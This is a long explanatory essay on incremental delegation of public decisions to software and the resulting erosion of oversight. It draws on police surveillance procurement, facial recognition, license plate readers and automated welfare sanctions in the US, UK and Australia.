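# Incremental delegation to AI in the public sector and the erosion of oversight

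## What it means for a public body to delegate a decision to software

A public body delegates a decision to software when it lets a program do part of what an official used to do in reaching that decision or carrying it out, whether or not a law provides for it. Often the program is added to equipment already in place. In New Orleans, Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, gathers street video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property. In 2022 Lagarde added live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past with a list of wanted people. About 200 of the cameras now have it, according to *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, a report by the public radio station WBHM. When the software found a likely match, an app alerted police officers on their phones.

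Project NOLA had no formal contract with the city. Individual officers downloaded the app and signed up, as Lagarde explained in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition* (2025). The arrangement ran for about two years before the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused it in April 2025 because it might violate a city ordinance. An officer who received an alert still had to decide whether to approach the person. But software had taken over the police work of finding that person in a crowd, using a list that a private group compiled.

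### Five degrees of delegation

How much an agency has delegated depends on how far the software goes before a person steps in. The software may store records, search them, recommend a course of action, set a default that takes effect unless an official overrides it, or act on its own.

When software only stores information, people still make nearly every decision. By 2024, the west London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had more than 2,000 public cameras, and its operators had captured 4,896 incidents and helped the Metropolitan Police make 535 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Hammersmith and Fulham builds on largest CCTV network per person in UK*. At this degree of delegation, an operator decides which recording to open and what in it matters.

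The same borough has since planned to move from storing footage to searching it with AI. FulhamSW6's *AI Powered Surveillance to Be Introduced Across the Borough* (2025) reports that the cabinet approved AI functions for 500 cameras in September 2025, and that officials expected these to let the council search footage for a face and trace a suspect's route across the borough. The operator still chooses whom to look for, but the software takes over the hours of watching that used to limit how many people anyone could follow.

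*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives an example of software that recommends. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning system combines administrative data into a risk score that helps county staff screen child welfare cases. Staff use the score as advice and make the decision themselves.

A default is harder to recognise, because it can look like a recommendation. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. Its "business rules" include or exclude records on set conditions, suggest which immigration action to consider next, and return the results in order of priority. The Home Office told the ICO, the regulator for data protection and public records, that the tool "provides recommendations only". Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and there are no targets for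 either. That description seems fair for a single case, but not for the order of work. The ranking stands unless managers refine the results, and a record that no rule selects never reaches the list.

In Australia, software has cancelled job seekers' income support without an official deciding each case. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system for penalising job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. The law used to require officials to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently missed these tasks without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament made these penalties discretionary, so an official had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically. By the time the head of the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024, 964 people had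 lost their income support without anyone considering their circumstances. Another 45 lost theirs automatically after the pause, under a related provision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that the agencies had acted contrary to law.

The degrees of delegation measure how much of the work people have handed over to software, and a higher degree does not always mean greater danger. Los Angeles and New York let software adjust traffic signals continuously, which is acting in the full sense, while a tool that only searches can expose the movements of everyone in a borough.

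### Formal authority and the work of deciding

Administrative law, which governs public agencies, treats delegation as a deliberate act. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes the American rules. Congress may give an agency power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The agency must then give its true reasons, consider the whole record, and usually let the public comment on new rules. Delegation to software is seldom subject to such requirements because formally nothing has been delegated, since the immigration caseworker still clicks accept or reject and the New Orleans officer still makes the stop.

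Santoro calls the resulting mistake the "oversight fallacy". Because a person reviews the output at the end, everyone assumes that a person is in charge. But the choices that determined the output were made earlier, when someone picked the data, the objective and the acceptable trade-offs. Santoro is writing about systems that learn and adjust themselves, and his fullest example is an invented city platform, so the essay is more an argument than a finding. The argument also applies to systems that do not learn. The Home Office insists that IPIC "is not trained", but someone still had to choose the conditions for putting a record on the list. A caseworker who rejects every bad recommendation still cannot correct an omission, because the missing case never appears on the screen.

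In Australia, the statute gave a human being a discretion that nobody exercised for more than two years. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department has since promised to put human decision-makers into the process and to keep cancellations on hold until it can show that they are lawful. One test of that remedy, based on Santoro's argument, is whether the new decision-makers will see enough of a person's circumstances to reach a different answer from the computer's. Theorists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which whoever delegates a task knows less about how it is done than whoever performs it.

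### Who reviews a public body's choices

Several institutions could in principle notice that software has taken over part of a decision, but each normally waits for a particular kind of event.

| Reviewer | What it examines | What brings it in |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature or city council | Whether to permit a practice, and on what terms | A bill, a vote on spending, a public controversy |
| Budget office | Cost and source of funds | A request for new money |
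| Procurement office | Price, competition, contract terms | A purchase or a renewal |
| Courts | Legality, reasons, the record behind a decision | A lawsuit or appeal |
| Inspector, auditor, ombudsman or regulator | Conduct against law and policy | A complaint, a disclosure by the agency, a planned inquiry |
| Public and press | Whatever they can find out | A comment period, a published notice, a records request |

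A purchase is the most dependable of these events. Hammersmith and Fulham's plan would cost £3.2 million, so it went to the cabinet in a written paper that listed the proposed functions and sites. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that other British councils have bought cameras with built-in facial recognition and detectors for weapons or "aggressive behaviour", and that the buyer chooses which functions to switch on. Switching one on later need not involve another purchase. In New Orleans, the people who hosted the cameras paid the connection fees, and the procurement office had no city contract to examine.

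Legislatures can act before an agency buys software, but they write rules for the practices they have in view. In 2022, the New Orleans council passed an ordinance that limited police use of facial recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee it. *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) pointed out that the council had assumed the police would do the searching. Project NOLA's software searched on its own and sent the police the results. After The Washington Post described the network in May 2025, a council member proposed rules for facial recognition data from third parties, but the proposal did not advance. Atlanta's council was still debating new rules in November 2026, when *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology* (Llerena, 2026) reported on a draft with three tiers of oversight.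 The draft would require public comment or full council approval before police could deploy high-impact tools.

Caputo notes that judges who cannot assess a technical choice can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence. But someone has to bring a case first, and a person whom software has moved up a list may not know there is anything to challenge.

The Australian ombudsman became involved largely because the department reported the problem itself. Departmental staff briefed the ombudsman's office in late November 2024, and the department's head did so on 4 December, five months after pausing the cancellations. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy body, raised the same concern. Both agencies had run quality checks throughout, but none caught the error.

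Members of the public can't object to a practice until they know about it. Liberty Investigates found through records requests that Preston had enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193, and neither council had consulted residents. Such requests don't always get full answers. When someone asked for IPIC's business rules, the Home Office released part of the material and redacted the rest, and the ICO (2024) ruled that it could lawfully withhold information under an exemption for immigration controls. In August 2025, the campaign group Privacy International complained to the same regulator about the Home Office's recommendation tools. The annexes to its complaint, *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, include user manuals and a training guide, many of them redacted.

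The table's last column does not include software updates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding them for American agencies through a "material-model-change trigger", which would require fresh procedure when an update in effect amends the rule a system applies. The lack of such a rule is only one of several reasons existing triggers tend to miss a series of small changes.

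### Function creep

Such a run of changes is usually called function creep, or mission creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) observed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise technology, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in what a data-processing system is supposed to do that is both "imperceptibly transformative" and "contestable". The change alters the kind of thing the system does but looks like more of the same, and people who recognised it might well dispute it.

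Ordinary innovation can transform a system as thoroughly as function creep does. According to the longer abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, the difference is that with function creep people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as a transformation that calls for discussion. By this standard, Hammersmith and Fulham's decision looks more like innovation than creep. In 2024 the responsible official ruled out facial recognition. A year later the cabinet openly reversed that position in a vote on a published plan, and as of August 2026 the live facial recognition cameras were not yet working. North Tyneside is closer to creep. The council announced its new cameras in a press release, but it runs watchlists on all 193 of them, adding people at the request of the local police, and one of its councillors complained that it had not been clear about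 what the cameras were.

Koops's test depends on what people understood at the time, and they may disagree about that. Lagarde maintains that he was open about facial recognition from the start, but the news still surprised many people in New Orleans. Creep may also be the normal course of things rather than a departure from it. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group, calls function creep the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems, since the capacity to take on further functions is one of their core features. The British cameras with their menus of optional detectors support that view. It is compatible with Koops's, however, because a vendor may foresee an expansion that the council that bought the product does not.

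Function creep can be defined more plainly as the spread of a tool or its data to purposes, users or capabilities beyond those first approved. This definition is easier to check against documents. Function creep can happen without further delegation, as when a second agency gains access to footage that people still watch themselves. Delegation can also increase while the purpose stays the same. For example, Hammersmith and Fulham's automatic searches would serve the crime-fighting aim that its cameras already had.

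### Oversight tools and the police record

Governments have three main tools for catching such changes. A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires public disclosure, and usually a council vote, before a city agency acquires or uses surveillance technology. An impact assessment is a structured account of an automated system's likely effects, written by the agency that wants to use the system. In an audit, someone other than the system's users compares what the users did with what the rules allowed or the agency promised.

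Most of the evidence on how these tools perform comes from policing. *Neighborhoods Watched*, a 2021 investigation by the New Orleans newsroom The Lens, reports that police surveillance systems have spread through American cities over two decades, mostly without formal oversight. That is long enough to follow a tool from its purchase through its later uses, and cities can be compared because many have faced similar choices under different rules. The process also leaves records. The Lens spent a year going through thousands of city documents to reconstruct how New Orleans built its system, including a $40 million plan that from late 2017 brought in cameras, license plate readers and a real-time crime center, a police hub for surveillance feeds.

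This record is biased because it is most complete where reporters and campaigners went looking. Police equipment is also unusually easy to notice. One resident The Lens interviewed began asking questions in 2018 because a camera was flashing red and blue over the community garden she managed. People get no such warning of a rule inside a benefits computer, and this less visible kind of software is common. According to Caputo, American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

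Other agencies may also go wrong when the law changes but their software does not. In the typical police case, a tool gains functions while the rules stay the same, but the Australian system gained none. Parliament changed the law, and a cancellation that had been mandatory one month required human judgment the next. A reviewer who checked only for new purchases or capabilities would have missed the change.

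## How police acquire technology without a policy decision

Elected officials can approve the purchase of a police tool without deciding what the police may do with it. Usually, someone in the department sees a need or hears a sales pitch, and the department then finds the money, agrees on a contract, gets approval and installs the product. At each step, officials make a practical decision and could also make a policy decision.

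| Step | What officials usually settle | Policy question they could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Need or sales pitch | Which product to buy | Should the police do this at all? |
| Money | Who pays | Does the funder's purpose match how the city will use the tool? |
| Contract | Price and length | What may the vendor add later, and who holds the data? |
| Approval | Whether to spend or accept the money | Who may use the tool, on whom, and within what limits? |
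| Installation | Whether the product works | Does it match what the council heard? |

The questions in the last column often go unasked because no one is responsible for asking them, and the council has little information beyond the department's own report.

### How departments choose a product

Hill and O'Connor (2024), in *Towards a Macro-Level Theoretical Understanding of Police Services' Acquisition of Risk Technologies*, review three theories of how police departments acquire technology. The first treats departments as rational buyers that acquire whatever serves their goals within a limited budget. The second describes how a product spreads from a few adventurous departments to the cautious majority. In the third, the "garbage can" model, problems and solutions pile up separately, and people match them when both happen to be at hand. Under this model, a department may acquire a product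 before it knows what the product is for, rather than starting from a problem and looking for the best way to solve it.

The evidence leans towards the garbage can model. Hendrix, Taniguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic policing philosophy and the acquisition of technology*, used a national survey of American police agencies to test whether they buy technology that fits their policing strategy. According to Hill and O'Connor, they found that agencies made these decisions independently of their strategies and goals. *Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions With Policing Strategy* (2018), based on a report by one of the same researchers, describes a similar pattern but concludes that technology has on the whole made American police more efficient and better at sharing information. A haphazard purchase can therefore still be useful, but if the department never stated a purpose, the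 council has nothing to compare later uses with.

For *The Acquisition and Implementation of Risk Technologies by Canadian Police Services*, Hill (2024) asked police services how they had picked their latest technology, and 15 answered that question. Ten had consulted another department within their own service, seven had informally checked what other services were using, and five said a grant or other outside funder had specified the product. Only two mentioned an approach from a vendor. The proportions are rough with so few answers, and buyers may not notice or admit how much a sales pitch swayed them.

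According to the City of Tustin's *10 Year Cooperative Purchase Agreement*, staff in the California city were evaluating a mid-year budget request when they "discovered" a suite of AI tools from Axon, the company that makes Tasers and police body cameras.

### Federal grants and three American cities

The body that pays for a police tool is often not the one that answers for its use. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) examines this split in federal grants, which Congress expanded after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that local police could help prevent terrorism. Between the 2003 and 2014 fiscal years, two Department of Homeland Security programs alone awarded $18.3 billion. That money also paid for training and other equipment, and few programs record how much goes to surveillance. In its 2012 program year, a Justice Department program that does list purchases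 helped 113 state and local governments buy license plate readers, which are cameras that log passing vehicles. The programs behind Crump's three case studies did not require local elected officials to take part in the decision.

Seattle's council learned that controlling police funding did not give it control over the technology police acquired. It had barred the use of certain funds for cameras in parks but had not banned the cameras, so in 2008 the police found other money and installed three in Cal Anderson Park without telling the council. That same year, the council authorised the police to accept about $3.6 million in federal money to train emergency workers for terrorist attacks. The ordinance did not mention a drone, but in 2010 the police bought one with about $82,500 of the grant. Council members found out from the news in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital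 rights group, sued for the federal list of authorised drone operators. One member recalled that when they asked where the drone had come from, someone answered that they had approved it two years earlier.

In May 2012, Seattle's council also voted unanimously to accept nearly $5 million in port security money for a mesh network, a wireless system linking cameras and other devices. Police officials told members that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, but the police also installed them in densely populated downtown areas with no port facilities. Even Bruce Harrell, an ally of the police who chaired the public safety committee, objected that oversight should not be "a twenty questions game". In February 2013 the mayor ended the drone program and held back the network. Reporters later revealed that the network could track anyone carrying a wi-fi device.

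The council responded in 2013 with the first American surveillance ordinance. It covered equipment but not software, so it did not apply to facial recognition, which the police chose to bring to the council anyway. More than two years later, the police had not sought approval for any purchase under the ordinance. Crump could not tell whether they had stopped buying such equipment or were relying on the ordinance's exemptions.

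Oakland city staff told the council early about plans for a Domain Awareness Center, but this made little difference. In 2009, three days before a federal deadline, they sent members a memorandum about a joint grant application with the port to fund the center. It would combine existing cameras and sensors in one system and "ultimately establish a citywide system". The idea seems to have come from federal grant administrators, who favoured regional projects. In July 2010 the public safety committee approved $2.9 million for the project in less than two minutes, without asking a question. The full council then approved it in a single vote with the other 64 items on its consent calendar, the list of business that members expect to be uncontroversial.

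Staff came back in 2013 to ask for up to $2 million more to connect further sources, such as school cameras. One committee member, Dan Kalb, asked whether the cameras were all on port property. The city's emergency manager replied that the center would "also integrate any existing cameras the city has". Kalb asked again, got no direct answer and moved on, and the committee approved the money unanimously. But members of the public had noticed the exchange, and Edward Snowden had exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency only weeks earlier. The council kept the project but demanded a privacy policy, which staff had still not written by January 2014. In March, 149 people signed up to speak. A closely divided council confined the center to the port, removed 40 traffic cameras from it and required the council's approval for any new capability. A citizens' task force then wrote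 a privacy policy, which the council adopted unanimously in 2015.

In the San Diego area, an agency hardly visible to voters acquired facial recognition. The Automated Regional Justice Information System, or ARJIS, shares data among police agencies and is part of a regional association of governments known mainly for planning transport and housing. In 2007 the Justice Department gave ARJIS $418,000 for a project that became a facial recognition system, which officers apparently first used in 2011. An officer photographed someone with a tablet, and within 15 seconds the software showed up to ten possible matches from local booking photos. By the time the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Investigative Reporting revealed the system in 2013, officers had 178 such tablets and 25 agencies were using it. Searching only booking photos limited whom officers could identify, but ARJIS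 had no written policy on how they could use the system.

Members of the association's board said they had been only vaguely aware of the program. Law enforcement officials held nine of the 15 votes on the committee that oversaw ARJIS, and a subcommittee of chiefs and sheriffs held most of the power. A review proposed giving elected officials six votes and law enforcement five, but the board gave each group six. The system had about 800 registered users by February 2015, when the board adopted a policy limiting the tool's use. Officers could use it only on people who could not identify themselves, and on people detained on reasonable suspicion who had no identification or seemed to be using false identification. The policy also required photos taken by officers to be deleted within a day.

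In Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, the federal government paid for the technology without asking for rules, and local officials wrote them only after a controversy. Grants make this easy because each side can assume that the other has thought about how the police will use the tool. The funder focuses on its own purpose, which in Seattle and Oakland was terrorism, while residents live with the effects on ordinary policing. The city sees money it does not have to raise. Ed Murray, who became Seattle's mayor after the dispute, said of federal funds that "we go after the money, maybe without thinking through" whether the city wants the equipment. In San Diego, the funder, the regional board and the police agencies all went years without writing a policy, though any of them could have written one.

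Crump picked these cases because journalists or nonprofits had exposed and documented them well, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. In *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology*, Crump (2021) later proposed a broad remedy nonetheless, calling for a federal law requiring local elected representatives to publicly approve all federally funded surveillance technology and adopt a formal policy for its use.

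### Trials, donations and other agencies' contracts

Private money can also remove a tool's cost from the debate. In December 2025, staff in Fresno, California, asked the council to let the police accept up to $205,000 from the Fresno Police Chief's Foundation for an Axon drone, according to the City of Fresno. The same request included two more drones, bought with a state grant and without competing bids. The council still had a vote, but it did not have to weigh the drones against libraries or road repairs. Asset forfeiture can have a similar effect where the law lets police keep the proceeds of property they seize.

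A free trial lets officers use a tool before there is a contract to approve. Hill and O'Connor write that members of several Canadian police services accepted a trial from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and appear to have used the software without any oversight. In Chula Vista, a city south of San Diego, about eight officers tested Axon's AI tools for several months in 2025 before the council voted on a $993,264 contract, Voice of San Diego reported. By then the police chief could recommend the product from experience. San Francisco has exempted some police technology from prior approval for a year. Beryl Lipton argues in Techdirt that trials can also be hard to end, citing Denver, where the mayor kept license plate readers running after the council had rejected a $666,000 extension.

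Cities can skip their own bidding by using a contract that another public body has negotiated. Ann Arbor, Michigan, did so in July 2026 through Sourcewell, a purchasing cooperative. The City of Ann Arbor's *Resolution to Approve a Master Services and Purchasing Agreement with Axon Enterprise* (2026) merged several contracts into a five-year deal worth up to $2.97 million and added drones. Using an existing contract saves staff a great deal of work, but a city that seeks its own bids must write down what it wants, and that document would be a good place to set limits.

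An amendment requires even fewer new decisions because the vendor is already in place. Pima County's *Tasers, Body Cameras and Data Services* (2025) describes a single amendment that would extend an Axon contract to 2036 and incorporate a second contract that the county had also awarded without competition. The amendment would add $45 million, bringing the total to about $71.6 million.

When a contract bundles several tools, a council can approve them all in one vote. In May 2026, staff in Savannah, Georgia, asked the council to approve a "contract consolidation with expanded services" that merged four Axon agreements. It covered body cameras, Tasers, drones and Fusus, which is software for real-time crime centers. The item's title gave a limit of $1,513,930.45, but that was the price of the first year alone. The City of Savannah's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract Consolidation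 with Expanded Services* (2026) puts the ten-year cost at $26.8 million, with no payment due until 2027. The agreement would run for one year with nine annual options to renew, so the city could choose each year to leave.

Bundling often saves money, at least compared with the vendor's prices for the separate parts, but it makes objecting to one part harder. In Glenwood Springs, Colorado, one purchase covered cameras, Tasers, drones, license plate readers and a tool that drafts police reports, according to the Post Independent's *Glenwood Springs approves Axon public safety technology contract*. A council member who disliked only the report-writing tool would have had to get it removed or vote against the whole package. San Diego's streetlight cameras came bundled with new street lighting.

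### How AI entered Chula Vista's contract

Chula Vista signed a general purchasing agreement with Axon in December 2023. The City of Chula Vista's *Amendment 1 to the Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2025) added AI to that agreement for 40 months. In the first year, the police would get automatic transcription and Draft One, which writes a first draft of a police report from body-camera audio. From October 2026, they would move to a broader plan called AI Era. The amendment leaves the definition of AI technology open-ended, describing it as functions in Axon's cloud services that "may include" evidence management, language tools and predictive analytics.

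The council approved the purchase before the police had written policies for using the AI. The contract amendment leaves that task to the police department, which "will develop policies" and share them with Axon and other agencies as a model. The amendment also commits the city to at least one case study on its use of the products, which Axon may cite publicly. The contract includes some protections, requiring officers to check the output and barring Axon from training its models on the city's content without a separate agreement.

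Six months later, in March, the council voted unanimously to let dispatchers use another product, Axon's Prepared, which transcribes and translates 911 calls, drafts summaries and raises alerts when it detects certain words (inewsource, 2026). It cost nothing extra because the existing contract included it. The department had not yet worked out how the AI would reroute non-emergency calls, and a spokesperson said it would decide during the rollout. An appendix to the 2025 amendment included a warning that Axon's AI "is not designed for emergencies". The warning reads as if it was written for a chatbot, and Prepared may have its own terms, but no council member or member of the public asked about it at the meeting or commented on the product at all.

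Chula Vista's council voted twice, in public, on products that staff had described. But the second vote had no price attached, and it left the most important choice about the new software to the people installing it.

### The cost of leaving a vendor

Once a police department depends on a product, it no longer fully controls its later choices. Joh (2017), in *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing*, argues that vendors keep control over police work long after a sale. When one company dominates a market, a department often has to accept its prices and design choices. Courts and the public may also be unable to examine how the software leads police to suspect particular people if the company treats it as a trade secret.

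Joh's clearest example is the stingray, a device that imitates a phone tower so that nearby phones reveal their identity and location. When its maker, the Harris Corporation, sought federal approval to sell it, regulators accepted a condition that police coordinate its purchase and use with the FBI. In practice, this meant that police departments had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Baltimore's 2011 agreement barred police from using information about the device in court without the FBI's written approval. If the FBI asked, the city had to seek dismissal of a case rather than reveal such information. Tucson promised Harris directly that it would not discuss the equipment without the company's consent. A police department bound by such terms cannot speak frankly to its city council about the tool, and the council can hardly compare it with an alternative.

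Police also come to depend on the companies that store their data. *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* describes vendors as racing to build the dominant platform for storing and searching police recordings. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, warns that cloud services are gathering the data of thousands of departments on corporate servers and letting companies control equipment remotely after installation. Chula Vista owns all the content it uploads, but moving years of evidence to a competitor while cases are pending would take work. Once one agency has adopted a system, others have reason to choose it too. In Clackamas County, Oregon, the sheriff's office arranged a ten-year deal for Axon cameras, and in April 2026 the district attorney sought about $1.9 million for Axon's AI tools to analyse video evidence, according to the county's *Approval of a Contract with Axon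 Enterprise* (2026).

Software subscriptions often continue unless a department acts to cancel them. *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars*, a 2026 *Police Chief Magazine* article by Matthew Barter and Ian Adams, explains that departments used to buy much of their software once and use it for years, but now often sign multiyear subscriptions with rising prices and automatic renewals. If the renewal date falls outside the budget cycle, the cost can go up with little discussion. Some contracts allow early termination, such as the Clackamas County sheriff's, which can end on 30 days' notice if the county decides that funding has not come through. This clause protects the budget, but it doesn't help residents who object to a feature the county can afford.

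Officials sometimes recognize the risk of depending on a vendor and sign the contract anyway. When San Jose combined its Axon contracts for Tasers and body cameras in October 2025, Mayor Matt Mahan asked whether the deal might create "platform dependence". Staff answered that the savings, $6.6 million over five years compared with Axon's other estimates, outweighed the risk, according to Local News Matters' *San Jose approves expanded Taser, body cam deal with Axon* (2025).

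### The police case for speed

Police have practical reasons not to wait for a policy debate. Chula Vista's dispatch manager told the council about staff shortages and rising call volumes. The police chief, Roxana Kennedy, said officers spent at least three hours of every ten-hour shift writing reports, and that AI would be "a huge time-saver". Delay can also cost money. Axon's quote for Chula Vista was about $1.28 million below the price of buying the parts separately, and it expired after two months.

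The claim that AI tools speed up report writing is doubtful. The Police Chief Magazine article cites a large evaluation, led by Adams, in which they did not. The same article reports better results for AI review of body-camera footage, which was associated with fewer negative encounters with the public in one large city agency when combined with supervision or officers' self-assessment. A short-staffed department therefore has good reason to find out which tools save time. Barter and Adams recommend comparing a group that uses the tool with a similar group that does not, because the impressions of a few early adopters cannot show its effect.

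Many purchases also look too small for a policy debate, and a council cannot debate every upgrade. Crump saw little threat to civil liberties in Seattle's drone, which weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes and was too loud to spy on anyone secretly. People were angry largely because the police had acquired it without telling them. The city ended up giving it to Los Angeles, where public opposition kept it grounded. Price is a poor guide to which purchases matter, since the software that now listens to Chula Vista's 911 calls cost nothing extra.

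Grant deadlines are the most concrete argument for speed. In 2013, an Oakland council member warned that the city could lose grant money if the council didn't approve it that night. But those deadlines applied to requesting and accepting the money. Oakland spent about three years building its center after the first vote, and San Diego took about four years to go from the grant to using facial recognition on the street. Either city could have written its rules in that time without delaying installation.

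## How installed technology gains new uses

After a city installs a tool, the police may use it for a new purpose, new users may gain access to it, someone may link its data to other records, or new software may add a capability. These changes often happen together, but different people approve them.

| Change | Example | Approval it normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | Detectives use traffic cameras to investigate a killing | A decision inside the police department, unless a law, contract or use policy limits the purpose |
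| New users | Police in another state search a city's plate records | A sharing setting that the department controls, within any limits in state law |
| New data | Plate readers start checking cars against an immigration list | A menu choice, or an agreement between agencies |
| New capability | Cameras that took still photos start to stream video | A council vote if it requires a purchase, and otherwise often none |

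In a city with a surveillance ordinance, the council may have to vote on any of these. With or without an ordinance, a new capability is the most likely to reach elected officials, because it often costs money. In November 2025, Oakland's police sought a $2.25 million contract to keep 292 license plate readers running and add 40 cameras with live video. A council committee deadlocked 2–2 after more than three hours, according to *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (Oakland North, 2025).

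### San Diego's streetlights, 2016 to 2020

San Diego's streetlight cameras gained a new use without any change to the equipment. On December 13, 2016, the city council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current, a General Electric business, according to the *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) by the San Diego City Attorney's Office. The company would fit about 8,600 streetlights with energy-saving LEDs and put sensors, including cameras, on about 4,200 of them. General Electric offered a $30 million loan, repayable over 13 years from the city's energy savings, so the project seemed to cost almost nothing. Voice of San Diego reported that staff recommended "immediate action" and that the hearings lasted only a few minutes. Council members asked mostly about the interest rate and maintenance.

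Officials presented the sensors as a way to study traffic, pedestrians and the air, but the papers before the council described broader uses. The ordinance listed "public safety" among the uses of the poles, after traffic control and parking. The contract's price schedule offered access to photos and video, and one page in the packet named "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" as possible services. Nobody asked about that page in 2016, and the council approved "public safety" as a use without deciding whether detectives should have the recordings. One council member, Chris Cate, remembered staff assuring him that police could not get the raw footage. In 2020 the city attorney cited the ordinance and the contract to show what the council could have known.

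Police first asked for footage in August 2018, after a fatal shooting in the Gaslamp Quarter. They had already arrested Jonathan Hernandez, 24, on suspicion of murder when they noticed a camera in a streetlight at the scene. The video showed that the man Hernandez shot had first attacked him with a folding street sign, and prosecutors dropped the homicide charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019). Lieutenant Jeffrey Jordon, who ran the program for the police, told Voice of San Diego that he was "hooked" from then on.

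City Hall gave the police permission without a council vote. In March 2019, seven months after the first request, the police department issued its own procedure for using the cameras. It ruled out facial recognition, plate readers and cameras that pan or zoom. It also stated that the department "may elect" to connect the streetlights to gunshot detectors and other video analysis, although Jordon later said that gunshot detection would need the council's approval. Separate rules from the city's sustainability department let the police chief decide who could view the raw video.

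The public learned about the police use in early 2019. Officials held a community meeting more than two years after the council's vote, and by then The San Diego Union-Tribune had reported that police were using the footage in dozens of investigations. Cate and Scott Sherman, another council member who had voted for the streetlights, found out only when a Voice of San Diego reporter contacted them that spring. Sherman called the process "exactly how you shouldn't run a government", though both thought the footage could be useful with proper oversight.

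Police requests kept growing after the disclosure. Officers had viewed footage in more than 140 investigations by early August 2019 and in 164 by September 10, according to a presentation titled City of San Diego's *Smart Streetlights* (2019). By late January 2020 the total was at least 246. Officers therefore averaged about 13 cases a month until September and at least 18 a month afterwards.

Most of the cases were serious. In June 2019 Jordon had told the council that police typically used the cameras after a violent crime. The September list included 35 homicides or attempted homicides and 16 fatal collisions, but also 11 cases of vandalism and one of illegal dumping. The Los Angeles Times reported that the department's internal policy at the time limited viewing to violent crimes, and described that policy as subject to change.

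In September 2020, San Diego Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the city to deactivate about 3,000 sensors and cameras until it had a surveillance ordinance. By then, police had used the footage to investigate hundreds of crimes, including some they classed as "looting/civil unrest" (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). The city passed its ordinance in 2022. In August 2023, the council approved cameras at 500 locations, this time with the plate readers that the 2019 procedure had forbidden (City of San Diego, 2023, *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight*). The council voted separately on the two capabilities, 7–2 for the cameras and 6–3 for the plate readers, so members could accept one and reject the other, as one member did (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*).

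### From stolen cars to a national network

License plate readers check each passing plate against a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. Early researchers treated them as a tool against car theft, and *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) reports a randomised experiment on that use. It requires little data storage, because the police can discard the record of any plate that isn't on the list. Wyoming lawmakers discussed a similar rule in autumn 2026, in a bill to delete irrelevant records within three minutes, according to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026).

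Once police keep the records from plate readers, detectives can use them in general investigations to look up where a car was before anyone suspected its driver of anything. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, made this affordable for small towns with solar-powered cameras that connect wirelessly to a central database. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) describes how officers can search by plate number, or by make, colour and details such as a bumper sticker or roof rack. Flock had more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states in 2025. A year later it had about 120,000, which produced some 20 billion plate scans a month, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

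Flock also made it easy to add users. Each police department controls the data from its own cameras and can share them with nobody, or with named agencies, agencies within a set radius, agencies in its state or agencies across the country. According to Flock's documentation, a department can turn on national sharing by checking a single box in the settings. The police department in Renton, Washington, for example, listed 91 organisations that shared their networks with it, but its logs recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks.

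Outsiders learn most of what they know about how this system is used from search logs obtained through public records laws. Officers must enter a reason for each search, and a department can see who has searched its cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) collected records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Many agencies searched thousands of networks across the country without any reason to think the vehicle they were looking for had left the area.

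Some of the searches in these logs were unrelated to stolen cars. EFF found in logs from January 2025 to March 2026 that school police in Buford, Georgia, a district with about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches to check whether families lived inside the district. Those checks made up over half of the force's searches, and some reached more than 5,800 networks. The district defended them as a way to prevent residency fraud. Elsewhere, several agencies looked up plates for employment checks, and 26 agencies looked them up for noise complaints, including loud music.

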